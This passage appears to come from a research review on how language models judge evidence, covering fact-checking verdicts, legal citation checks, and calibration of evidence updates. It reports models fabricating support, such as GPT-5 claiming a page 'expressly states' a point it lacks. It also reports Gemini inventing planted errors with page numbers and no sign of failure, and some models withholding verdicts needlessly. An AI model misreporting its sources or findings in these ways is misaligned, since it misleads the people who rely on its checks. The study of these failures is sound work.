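Evidence can also fail to settle a claim because it conflicts. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting. Xu counted how often they chose "supported" or "refuted" when the reference label was one of the other two. Xu calls choosing one side of conflicting evidence "cherry-pick override".

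The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims for which human annotators gathered evidence from the web and wrote it up as questions and answers. Xu used 150 claims labelled conflicting, 35 labelled not enough evidence, 50 supported and 50 refuted. Every model received all the annotators' evidence, so none could have missed one side because of a poor search. The instructions also encouraged the models to answer "conflicting". They listed four situations that call for this verdict, told the models not to reduce a mixed case to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting".

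The models still often took a side:

| Model | Took a side on conflicting evidence | Took a side on insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% |
| Majority vote of three older models | 18.7% | 17.1% |

These figures include wrong verdicts of "refuted", so they are not false-support rates. One of Xu's examples is the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" (a lack of oxygen). The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The three older models together answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96 per cent, so they overstated the evidence against the claim.

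The three older models were nearly as confident when they wrongly took a side on conflicting evidence (90 per cent on average) as when they correctly took a side on one-sided evidence (93 per cent). In 13 of the 27 errors for which Xu had all three votes, one model had correctly declined to take a side, but the other two outvoted it.

Xu repeated the test on claims paired with two sentences from different versions of the same Wikipedia article, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. The four newer models judged the claim either supported or refuted in 24 to 38 per cent of these cases. Some of those verdicts may have been reasonable, since the later version may have updated the earlier one. In the same test, three of the four models gave such verdicts even more often when the evidence was insufficient.

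The wording of the instructions had a large effect. When Xu only named the four verdicts and described each in a few words, the newer models took a side on 59 to 64 per cent of the conflicting AVeriTeC claims. The detailed instructions therefore prevented many errors, but it is unclear whether they helped the models recognise conflict or only made them answer "conflicting" more often. Xu's paper is inconsistent on this point. In one passage, Xu reports that the short instructions led to fewer wrong verdicts of "conflicting" on one-sided evidence, and in another that the detailed instructions did.

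Small differences between the models also mean little. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through a different hosting service, with the same instructions and claims, its rate on conflicting evidence fell from 48 to 39 per cent.

### Recognising a conflict and ignoring it

A model that gives a one-sided verdict may have missed the conflict in the evidence, or it may have detected the conflict and given that verdict anyway. To find out which, Xu showed each model the claim and the evidence again in a new conversation, without the list of verdicts. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required a model that answered yes to quote a passage for each.

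GPT-5.6 Terra quoted both sides for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. Where the evidence was one-sided and their first verdict had been right, the models reported a conflict in only 7.5 and 11.6 per cent of cases respectively, so they were not simply finding conflict everywhere.

Xu decided in advance to trust this probe only for models that recognised a conflict in at least 70 per cent of the cases they had themselves judged "conflicting". The other two models did so in only 56 and 54 per cent of such cases, so their results are weak evidence either way.

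The probe shows that two models could identify the conflict when asked about it, but they may not have done so while reaching their first verdict, when the question was different. In a second experiment that bears more directly on this, Xu had the models list the evidence for and against each claim, then gave them their own lists when asking for a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on 27 conflicting claims, and its list included evidence for the other side in 18 of those cases. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side on 33, and its list included opposing evidence in 23.

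All these results assume that the claims labelled "conflicting" have conflicting evidence, which is doubtful in some cases. Xu asked two people to review 20 of the claims using the same written rules. One thought three claims should keep the label and the other thought two should, but they chose none of the same claims. Xu did not complete the larger review and presents the rates only as disagreement with AVeriTeC's labels.

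### Questions about research that is inconclusive

In medicine, the right answer is often that research has not settled the question. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested whether models recognise this. They started with 8,533 abstracts from Cochrane reviews, which combine the available studies on a medical question. GPT-4o turned each abstract into a question with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-5 then had to answer from memory, so the test measures what the model has learned about the state of the evidence rather than how well it reads a source.

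GPT-5 answered 67.8 per cent of the questions correctly, but its results varied widely by type of answer. In the table, recall is how often GPT-5 was right when the correct answer was of a given type. Precision is how often it was right when it gave an answer of that type. F1 is an average of the two that is closer to the lower one.

| Right answer | Questions | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
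| Yes | 5,167 | 76% | 84% | 0.80 |
| No | 2,309 | 65% | 58% | 0.61 |
| No evidence | 1,054 | 37% | 30% | 0.33 |

In Wang and Chen's results, GPT-5 answered "no evidence" often enough, but mostly to questions where that answer was wrong. Its recall of 37 per cent means about 390 correct answers of "no evidence". If those were 30 per cent of all its "no evidence" answers, it must have given about 1,300, which is more than the 1,054 questions for which the answer was right. These figures do not quite support Wang and Chen's conclusion that the model tends to give confident answers and reports uncertainty too rarely.

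By the same arithmetic, GPT-5 answered "yes" to about 22 per cent of the questions whose reference answer was "no" or "no evidence". This is the nearest thing here to a false-support rate. Some of those "yes" answers may have been right, because GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and some were inaccurate. When Wang and Chen checked 100 of GPT-4o's questions and answers against the abstracts, 86 matched fully and six matched in part.

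When Wang and Chen showed GPT-5 the right abstract for each of 500 questions it had got wrong, it answered 79 per cent of them correctly. From this they estimate that it would score 93 per cent on the whole test with abstracts, assuming that the abstracts would not turn any right answers into wrong ones. They do not break this result down by type of answer, so it is unclear how often GPT-5 would still answer "yes" when the abstract reports no evidence.

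### Withholding a verdict when the evidence is there

Models can also be too cautious. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ten models used the same evidence to judge 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and a more difficult successor to FEVER. By the reference labels, 215 of the claims were supported or refuted, but each model labelled between 17 and 82 of these "not enough information". Larger models were not consistently less cautious. The smallest, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), had the lowest count, 17, while a Qwen model with 122 billion had 28.

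The researchers did not check whether the ten models had received all the relevant evidence, so some of this caution may have been justified. They did check this in a separate run with the smallest model, where 34 supported or refuted claims ended up as "not enough information". For 33 of those claims, the model had received all the evidence the annotators relied on.

In 15 of the 33 cases, the model itself withheld the verdict. For example, the text described a film as science fiction, but the model did not conclude that a claim calling it a horror film was false. For four other claims, the model had evidence that the story came from a satirical or fake news site, but still did not label the claim refuted. Some of these answers are defensible under a strict convention about what a reader may infer.

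In the other 18 cases, the model had given a different verdict and the fact-checking program changed it under the cautionary rules mentioned earlier. Without those rules, five of the 18 verdicts would have been false support. In each of the five, the model concluded in its written reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model found the sentence that says the holiday honours those contributions and correctly explained that it refutes the claim, but still entered "supported".

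### The coverage rule

One rule in the program from *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* checks how much of a claim the evidence covers. For the claim "this drug reduces migraine pain and prevents attacks", the 40-patient report described at the start supports the first part but doesn't address the second, so "supported" would be the wrong verdict for the whole claim. The program has the model report what share of the claim's assertions the evidence covers. If the model's verdict is "supported" but that share is too low, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information".

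The rule works only if the model's estimate of coverage is reliable. One of the ten models, Muse Glimmer, often answered "supported" while reporting coverage below the required level, and the rule changed 15 of its verdicts. Together, the program's rules made 17 of that model's correct verdicts wrong and corrected only two wrong verdicts. In the separate run with the smallest model, the coverage rule never changed a verdict.

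Across all ten models, the rules changed 114 verdicts. Of these, 57 went from right to wrong, 22 went from wrong to right, and 35 were wrong both before and after. The rules were still a minor source of excess caution. In 391 of the 476 cases where a supported or refuted claim ended up as "not enough information", the model had chosen that verdict itself.

A strict checker can also make other systems look less reliable than they are. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran several checkers on the same AI-written scientific texts. The most lenient one found about 3 per cent of the citations unsupported, and a strict one found 14 to 18 per cent. Much of the difference came from false alarms, because the strict checkers recognised only a quarter of the supported claims.

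### How the test affects the direction of error

A model that is too cautious in one test can be too ready to take a side in another. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, the small Qwen model also searched a small set of passages and then judged 65 claims that the two FEVER collections label "not enough information". For 39 of these claims, the set contained nothing on the subject, and the model got one wrong. For the other 26, the set included sentences that annotators had chosen for a closely related claim, and the model got 15 wrong.

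The researchers then had the model search the whole of Wikipedia, where it could find pages on the subject of every claim. It got 51 of the 65 claims wrong, calling 48 of them supported or refuted. Some of these verdicts may have been sound, since nobody checked whether the model had found evidence that the annotators missed. But results within the small set showed the same pattern, in which the model rarely called a claim supported or refuted when it had only irrelevant text to read, but often did when the text was on a related subject.

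How often models find false support also depends on how researchers write the unsupported claims. *When Verification Fails* (2026) reports that on three established tests, which use clinical trial reports, scientific tables and charts, models were better at rejecting unsupported claims than at accepting supported ones. A model could do well on the unsupported claims in those tests by checking only the most prominent part of each claim. The researchers therefore wrote claims in which the source supports the most prominent part but not the whole. A model that checks only that part would wrongly accept these claims, and the models tested accepted too many of them.

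## What do models say the source contains when their verdict is wrong?

When a model wrongly answers "supported", it often gives a reason, which may include a false statement about the source. The most detailed evidence comes from law. Verma gave models passages from court opinions and lawyers' briefs in which one citation led to the wrong text, then asked them whether that text supported the passage and why. The models nearly always detected a citation to an unrelated case but often missed one to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 frequently defended these wrong citations by claiming that the page stated the point outright.

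### Wrong case or wrong page

An American case citation gives the volume and page where a decision begins, and often the exact page that supports the point. In "217 F.R.D. 309, 322", the decision begins on page 309 of volume 217 of a series abbreviated F.R.D., and the support should be on page 322. Verma altered real citations in three ways:

| Alteration | What the model then reads |
|---|---|
| Replaces the citation with one from an unrelated document | A different case, usually on a different subject |
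| Replaces it with another case cited earlier in the same document | A different case on a related subject |
| Changes only the exact page number | A different page of the right case |

About 2,000 citations came from CLERC, a collection of court opinions, and about 750 from BriefMe, a collection of briefs. Verma used only citations that directly support a legal point, leaving out those that give background or record a case's history. If a citation named an exact page or range of pages, the model received only that text, so it did not have to search the full source. BriefMe omits the paragraphs before each passage, so Verma could not make the second alteration there.

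Verma tested thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ran GPT-5.4 both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of fourteen configurations. Six of them show the range of results:

| Model | Unrelated case caught (opinions) | Related case caught (opinions) | Wrong page caught (opinions) | Wrong page caught (briefs) | Valid citations rejected (opinions) | Valid citations rejected (briefs) |
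|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 79.6% | 34.9% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.6% | 73.6% | 38.4% | 51.5% | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 77.0% | 11.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 82.0% | 13.1% | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 54.0% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 82.7% | 11.0% | 11.9% |

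In all fourteen configurations and both collections, the models caught 93 to 100 per cent of the citations to unrelated cases. They caught only 37 to 61 per cent of the citations to the wrong page in opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. The figures for briefs are less precise because BriefMe has only 145 citations with exact page numbers. A wrong page presumably omits the point more often than it contradicts it, and Demir and Canbaz also found missing support harder to detect than contradiction.

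Newer or larger models did not always catch more wrong pages. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught fewer than GPT-5 in both collections. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest in opinions but also rejected the fewest valid citations. GPT-4o caught the most but rejected more than a third of valid citations. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 59.8 per cent of wrong pages in opinions, up from 48.5 per cent without it, and rejected a slightly smaller share of valid citations.

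Verma's explanation is that the models accept a text on the right subject without checking for the specific point. A page from the right case usually concerns the same dispute, and often the same law. One of the rare misses on an unrelated case fits this explanation. The brief originally cited a case about drawing electoral districts, and the random replacement happened to be on the same subject. The model accepted the replacement, although it does not contain the words the brief quotes.

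But a related subject does not always mislead the models. In a small side test, Verma replaced the cited case with one that it mentions only to criticise or to explain why it does not apply. The models caught 68 to 100 per cent of these replacements. This was a higher share than they caught of the wrong pages in opinions, although Verma suggests that such replacements may be harder to detect than wrong pages.

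Some of the "wrong" pages may support the passage by chance. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection, and on average they agreed with Verma's labels 88 per cent of the time for opinions and 84 per cent for briefs. GPT-5 accepted 44.5 per cent of the wrong pages in opinions. If 12 per cent of those labels were mistaken, those errors could explain at most 12 of the 44.5 percentage points. But the check was small, and the analysts had the whole cited decision, whereas the models had only the page.

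Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, also found that models had the most trouble with wrong page numbers. They planted errors in excerpts from briefs and let models search legal databases and the web. GPT-5 found 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers, 83 per cent of the misdescribed rulings, and 95 per cent of the quotations with a word or two swapped. This is partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. Verma supplied the text of the page, so such gaps should not explain the errors in that test.

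### How GPT-5 defended its mistakes

Verma also examined GPT-5's explanations for the wrong-page citations it had accepted, and counted roughly two-thirds that claimed the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that is not there. In one example, a court cites a decision for the rule that judges should try to reconcile a jury's answers, but the altered citation leads to a page about a company's business reasons in an antitrust dispute. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "expressly holds" that the court must adopt a consistent view.

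The two-thirds figure covers only wrong verdicts. For opinions, GPT-5 accepted 44.5 per cent of the wrong pages. If the two-thirds figure applies equally there, GPT-5 would accept about 30 per cent of all wrong-page citations while making a claim of this kind. Verma does not report how often GPT-5 used the same phrases about valid citations, where they might be true.

The figure may also overstate how often GPT-5 made a false attribution. In a fuller account of the errors, Verma includes "directly supports" among the phrases, but a model can use those words to judge a page without claiming that the page contains any particular statement. GPT-5 may also have copied the words "explicitly states" from a sample answer in Verma's instructions, although copying them would not make the claim true.

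Many of the passages contain a quotation, so a simple text search can check objectively whether the quoted words are on the page. When GPT-5 accepted the wrong page for such a passage, the words were missing from the page 92 per cent of the time. The quotations were already in the passages, so GPT-5 did not invent them. In the other 8 per cent of cases, the words were on the page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept it.

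### The casino prospectus

Verma's main example of an invented statement is mistaken. It concerns the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which specific warnings in an investment prospectus can make an optimistic forecast in the same document legally harmless. In the passage, a court writes that the doctrine simply reflects the idea that statements "must be analyzed in context". The court quotes these words from *Rubinstein v. Collins* and adds that *Rubinstein* cites page 364 of a case about bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371.

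GPT-5 accepted a citation to page 371 of a case, claiming that the case "explicitly says" that judges must consider an alleged misrepresentation "within the context in which it was communicated". Verma calls this a fabricated paraphrase that does not appear on the page, which according to Verma is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City.

Judge Becker's published decision for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, does contain that sentence on page 371. It ends with "in which the speaker communicated it", where GPT-5 wrote "in which it was communicated". The court's main discussion of the doctrine begins on the same page, and the passage about competition is on page 370. So GPT-5 slightly misquoted a real sentence and had good grounds for accepting page 371. Verma does not publish the full text that GPT-5 received, so it is unclear whether the sentence was in that text or came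 from GPT-5's training data.

The passage's quotation, "must be analyzed in context", comes from *Rubinstein*. It is not on page 364 of the casino decision either, where Becker writes that a statement "must be considered in context". A search for the quoted words would therefore fail for the original citation as well as the altered one. If other passages in the test also quote one case while citing another, the 92 per cent figure includes quotations that nobody should expect to find on the cited page.

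A single bad example has little effect on the main results, which are based on hundreds of citations. But it casts some doubt on the two-thirds figure, because counting invented statements requires having the right text for each page.

### Telling the model to check the page

Verma then wrote stricter instructions to prevent these mistakes. Under the new instructions, the model had to:

- check that any words quoted in the passage appear in the text it received, and reject the citation if they do not;
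- check that this particular text supports the specific point, rather than only covering the same subject;
- avoid claiming that the text "expressly states" something unless those words or a close paraphrase are there.

Verma also added a worked example of a wrong page from the right case. It is the jury case above, which is also in the test, but one item can hardly affect the results.

Every configuration caught more wrong pages with the new instructions. The gains were 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and 7 to 36 points in briefs. The models also rejected more valid citations, by between 1 and 25 points. Five models illustrate the results on opinions. The last column gives d′, the measure of how well a model separates supported from unsupported claims, calculated here from Verma's figures:

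| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% | 0.92 → 1.17 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% | 1.33 → 1.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 1.39 → 1.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.9% → 57.6% | 12.8% → 18.8% | 1.08 → 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 1.41 → 1.12 |

With the instructions, d′ on opinions rose for 12 of the 14 configurations, by 0.08 to 0.28, stayed the same for Claude Sonnet 4 and fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the models therefore became slightly better at telling good citations from bad, although much of the gain came from a stricter threshold. Verma's conclusion that the instructions made the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective" is thus a little too harsh. These d′ values are rough because many of the valid citations had no exact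 page number, and for those the model read the whole decision.

The rule about quotations accounts for only part of the improvement, since GPT-5 caught 10.5 points more of the wrong pages even when the passage contained no quotation, compared with 14.1 points more when it did. The same rule may explain some of the additional false alarms, because a model that followed it strictly would reject the valid citation to page 364 of the casino decision. Whether the stricter instructions are worth using depends largely on how many of the citations are valid.

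### Inventing errors instead of support

A model asked to find errors in a document may invent errors instead of supporting evidence. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "fragile" for "robust") and an absurd phrase (such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain"). They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find the errors.

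| Papers per request | Planted errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the requests with eight papers, Gemini's output listed errors containing absurd phrases such as "telepathic squirrel" and "quantum-powered toaster", which appear in none of the papers. Each invented error came with a page number, the supposed original wording and a reason. The output never indicated that the model had been unable to do the job. The invented errors had the same format as the genuine findings, so a reader could not tell them apart without opening the papers.

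Parekh and colleagues present this as a collapse that comes with larger batches, but the failed requests contained eight papers, only one more than the request in which Gemini found 15 of 21 errors. It seems at least as likely that Gemini could not open the links, which the researchers acknowledge they cannot rule out. If so, it was describing papers it had not seen, which is a different failure from misreading them. The researchers also tested only one model and ran each part of the test once.

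In both studies, the model invented what it was asked to look for. Verma asked whether a page gave support, and GPT-5 claimed support that was not there. Parekh and colleagues asked for planted errors, and Gemini made up others in the same absurd style. A false attribution can therefore count against a document as well as in its favour. A program could easily catch these particular inventions by searching each paper for the reported phrase.

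### Opinions that become facts

Other misstatements are harder to catch with a text search. Hagar and colleagues, who tested AI tools on documents about TikTok, found unsupported statements in 12 of 40 answers. Several contained fabricated quotations. More often, the tools added their own interpretation or turned someone's opinion into a general statement, as with the senator's remarks described earlier. Even when they hedged with phrases such as "is seen as", they did not say who held the view. A search would find the senator's words in the document but would not show that the answer had left out the senator's name.

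In one of the more serious errors, ChatGPT described a possible TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, a claim that does not appear in the document it cited.

Google's NotebookLM, which provides citations with its answers, made unsupported statements in 2 of 15 answers (13 per cent), compared with 40 per cent of the answers from ChatGPT and from Gemini. With so few answers, the difference could be due to chance. One researcher marked all the answers, and all the documents covered one topic. The tools answered questions rather than judging claims, so the study shows how models misdescribe documents in general, not how they defend a wrong verdict.

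Models also misdescribe pictures. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that label combinations of images and text as harmful or harmless and explain why. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, they broke each explanation into separate visual claims and checked them against the image. When a small Qwen model simply reasoned before answering, between 19 and 27 per cent of its visual claims had no support in the image, depending on the test. One method of producing more elaborate explanations raised the model's accuracy on one test from 66 to 72 per cent, but the unsupported share rose from 27 to 36 per cent. These figures cover all the explanations, including those for correct labels.

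### Do explanations of wrong answers ignore the other side?

An explanation can also mislead without inventing anything, by mentioning only the evidence that favours its conclusion. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, reports that explanations of wrong answers mentioned more contradicting evidence than explanations of right ones. This seems to be evidence against such omissions causing most wrong answers, because one might then expect explanations of wrong answers to be especially one-sided.

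Patil had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, sort film reviews, news items and short descriptions into categories and explain each choice. To identify the evidence in each text, Patil trained simple classifiers that add up a weight for every word, so that anyone can see which words count for or against the classifier's answer. Patil then measured what share of the strongest words on each side appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. With up to five words a side and one of the two types of classifier, the averages were:

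| Texts | Supporting words mentioned, right answers | Supporting words mentioned, wrong answers | Contradicting words mentioned, right answers | Contradicting words mentioned, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 27.7% | 21.2% | 13.0% | 19.8% |
| News items | 53.4% | 47.2% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| Short descriptions | 51.5% | 30.2% | 12.0% | 21.1% |

Explanations of wrong answers appear less one-sided in these figures, but "supporting" and "contradicting" refer to the simple classifier's answer, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's. Suppose a review praises a film's wonderful cast but calls the film dull. The classifier correctly answers "negative", while DeepSeek-R1 wrongly answers "positive" and mentions the wonderful cast. Patil's method counts "wonderful" as a contradicting word, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's answer.

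Film reviews have only two labels, so this happens with every contradicting word whenever DeepSeek-R1 and the classifier disagree. If both make the same mistake, the contradicting words do count against DeepSeek-R1's answer. Patil does not report the two cases separately.

A further experiment suggests that the contradicting words often misled DeepSeek-R1. The model's accuracy was 87.7 per cent when Patil removed these words from the news items, compared with 85.4 per cent after random removals. The explanations of wrong answers may therefore have mentioned the words because they favoured those answers, in which case the explanations could be as one-sided as any others. Patil's method also considers only words in the text, so it cannot detect evidence that the model made up.

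## Do models overrate how strong evidence is?

Models often misjudge how strong evidence is, but whether they rate it too high or too low varies with the model and the task. Four small models that graded search results graded too high far more often than too low. On cancer research, however, GPT-5 rated the evidence slightly more strictly than human experts did. In all these cases there is actual evidence to assess, as there is in the 40-patient report on the migraine drug.

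### Weight of evidence

Statisticians measure weight by comparing how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. Suppose 80 per cent of such trials would show pain scores as low as those in the report if the drug eases pain, and 10 per cent would if it does nothing. The result is then eight times as probable if the drug works. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor. The *weight of evidence* is its logarithm, usually given in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm). A ratio of 8 has a weight of about 9 decibans, a ratio of 1 has a weight of zero, and evidence against a claim has a negative weight.

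By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a claim after seeing the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If the trial's likelihood ratio is 8, someone who gave the drug a 50 per cent chance of working (odds of 1 to 1) should move to odds of 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. A sceptic who gave it a 1 per cent chance should move to only 7 per cent, even though both give the trial the same weight.

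The same rule also works backwards. If a model states a probability $p_0$ before reading a result and $p_1$ after it, the weight it gave the result is

$$w = 10\log_{10}\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

When the probability assigned to a claim rises from 50 to 88 per cent, its odds rise from 1:1 to 7.3:1, a weight of evidence of 8.7 decibans. To find out whether that is too much, researchers need many such changes and a record of which claims turned out to be true.

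### Updates larger than the evidence justifies

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected this information for biology. Each item in their test includes a hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a certain gene more active in one line of cancer cells. It also includes up to 16 results from related experiments, for instance on the same drug in other cells. The reference label comes from an experiment that tested the hypothesis directly, and the models are not given that experiment's result. These direct experiments support half of the hypotheses.

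To measure updates, the researchers asked each model for the probability of each of 768 hypotheses, first with no evidence, then with one result, then with two, and so on up to 16. Each added result gave one update, with a weight. The researchers grouped updates of similar weight and checked how often the hypotheses in each group turned out to be supported. They compared these with cases where the model started from a similar probability but barely changed it.

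They summarised the comparison as a slope, the real change in the odds for each deciban of weight the model gave. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they were larger than the outcomes justified.

Every model had a slope below 1. The table shows three versions of Qwen3, an open Chinese model. The researchers trained two of them to give accurate probabilities and named these Ibis0. One states a probability in text, while the other, the classifier, has a modified final layer that outputs only a number. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25. The last column is this report's own calculation from the slopes.

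| Model | Brier score | Slope | Probability justified when the model moves from 50% to 88% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 without extra training or written reasoning | 0.334 | 0.13 | 56% |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.41 | 69% |
| Ibis0 stating a probability directly | 0.193 | 0.89 | 85% |

For the classifier, multiplying the 8.7 decibans by 0.41 gives 3.5 decibans, or odds of about 2.3 to 1 (69 per cent). The slopes of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 fell between 0.13 and 0.89. Their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, both worse than the score from always answering 50 per cent.

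The classifier had the best Brier score, yet its updates were more than twice as large as they should have been. This is possible because the Brier score depends only on the model's final probability, which partly reflects its prior knowledge. On hypotheses about human genetics, the classifier gave the right answer an average probability of 73 per cent with no evidence, and 16 results added only five percentage points. Errors in successive updates can also cancel out. A model that moves from 50 to 88 per cent on one result and back to 69 per cent on the next may end at the right probability after overrating both results.

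The classifier was also less consistent than the other Ibis0 models. A consistent model should give a supporting and a refuting result shown together the same weight as the sum of their separate weights. For the classifier, these two weights differed by 4.2 decibans. It also gave results about 1 deciban more weight when they came early.

### Overreaction in both directions

On average, every model that Igoe and colleagues tested raised its probability after supporting results and lowered it after refuting ones. Updates that are too large therefore overstate the evidence against a hypothesis as well as the evidence for it, so a low slope does not mean that a model leans towards "supported". The models without extra training also gave probabilities that were too low overall for the share of hypotheses that were true.

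Igoe and colleagues warn that random variation exaggerates the problem in models that write out their answers, because such a model may give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Suppose it answers 50 per cent before a worthless result and, by chance, 60 per cent after it. The calculation counts the difference as 1.8 decibans of weight, although the real odds have not changed. This error pulls the slope towards zero.

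The classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so its slope of 0.41 does not have this problem. But the classifier is a specially modified model that nobody uses as a chatbot. How far GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 overreact is less certain. The slope of 0.89 may make its model look better than it is, for a different reason. The calculation leaves out updates of exactly zero, and this model did not change its answer after 68 per cent of the results. If some of those results should have changed its answer, the model underreacted to them, and the slope does not reflect that.

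Models may also give weight to the wrong kind of evidence. Biologists ranked types of result by how directly each bears on a hypothesis. In the drug experiments, Claude Opus 5 gave genome-wide summaries more weight than measurements of the gene in question. In human genetics, every model gave more weight than the biologists would to findings about the same genetic variant but a different trait. The researchers accept that errors in the biologists' ranking could explain part of the disagreement.

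Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, changed the quality of the evidence. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models, passages of different kinds along with each question, and asked for an answer and a confidence level. GPT-4o's results on science questions were:

| Passage | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
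| Same passage, plus sentences contradicting about half of it | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Contradicts the right answer | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Unrelated | 86.1% | 70.0% |

The added contradictions barely lowered the model's confidence or its accuracy. The confidence was therefore no less justified than before, but a reader could not tell from it that the passage contradicted itself. Unrelated passages lowered confidence by six points, though they should not have changed it. Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker evidence for the same answer, such as a controlled experiment and an eyewitness account. The stronger evidence raised confidence, as it should, but did not always improve accuracy.

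### Grades of clinical evidence

In medicine, reviewers usually express the strength of evidence as a grade. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Each model had to grade the evidence behind short clinical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. The models saw the claims but not the studies behind them, so the test measures what a model has learned about the evidence or can guess from the wording.

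Tayebi Arasteh also tried to read the grade from each model's activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. For each grade, a linear estimator multiplies every activation by a weight and adds up the results, and the grade with the highest total wins. The estimator learned its weights from 14,425 claims with known grades, while the language model itself stayed the same. These are the median results on 3,093 other claims, when the models had no examples to follow:

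| | Linear estimator | Grade the model stated |
|---|---|---|
| Right grade | 47% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the reference grade | 0.34 | −0.03 |

Random grades would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the stated grades were no better than chance. Eight worked examples did not help. Six of the 22 models are missing from the right-hand column because they ignored the format or gave nearly every claim the same grade.

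The estimator graded 47 per cent of the claims correctly. A program that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5 per cent, because that was the right grade for 1,501 of the 3,093 claims. The correlation is better evidence that the activations contain some information about the grade, since a constant answer could not produce a correlation.

Tayebi Arasteh ran several checks to find out what that information was. The scores below show how well each method separates claims of one grade from the rest, averaged over the grades, with 50 as chance and 100 as perfect:

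| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear estimator | 72 |
| Linear estimator trained on shuffled grades | 45 |
| Claim length, hedging words and word rarity only | about 61 |
| Word and letter patterns in the claim, without a language model | 79 |
| Linear estimator trained on two grading systems and tested on a third | 52 |

The estimator failed when the grades were shuffled, so it had found a real pattern. But simple word statistics predicted the grade better than the activations did, and adding the activations to them did not improve the result. The pattern also disappeared when the grading system changed. The estimator had mostly learned which words go with each grade in these collections, rather than how strong the evidence is.

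Another check tested whether the estimator was really detecting truth. Tayebi Arasteh assembled claims in which grade and truth were unrelated, and the pattern for grade predicted their truth no better than chance. But nearly all the low-grade claims came from one source and the high-grade claims from others, so the estimator could have told the grades apart by source.

The reference grades are also a weak standard. Of the 20,611 graded claims, 19,870 come from a single database of trial reports, and their grades depend on an automatic estimate of each trial's risk of bias. Trials in the best band are graded moderate, those in the middle band low, and those in the bottom band very low. A doctor who saw only the claim would probably struggle to guess the band too.

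### Which way the grades were wrong

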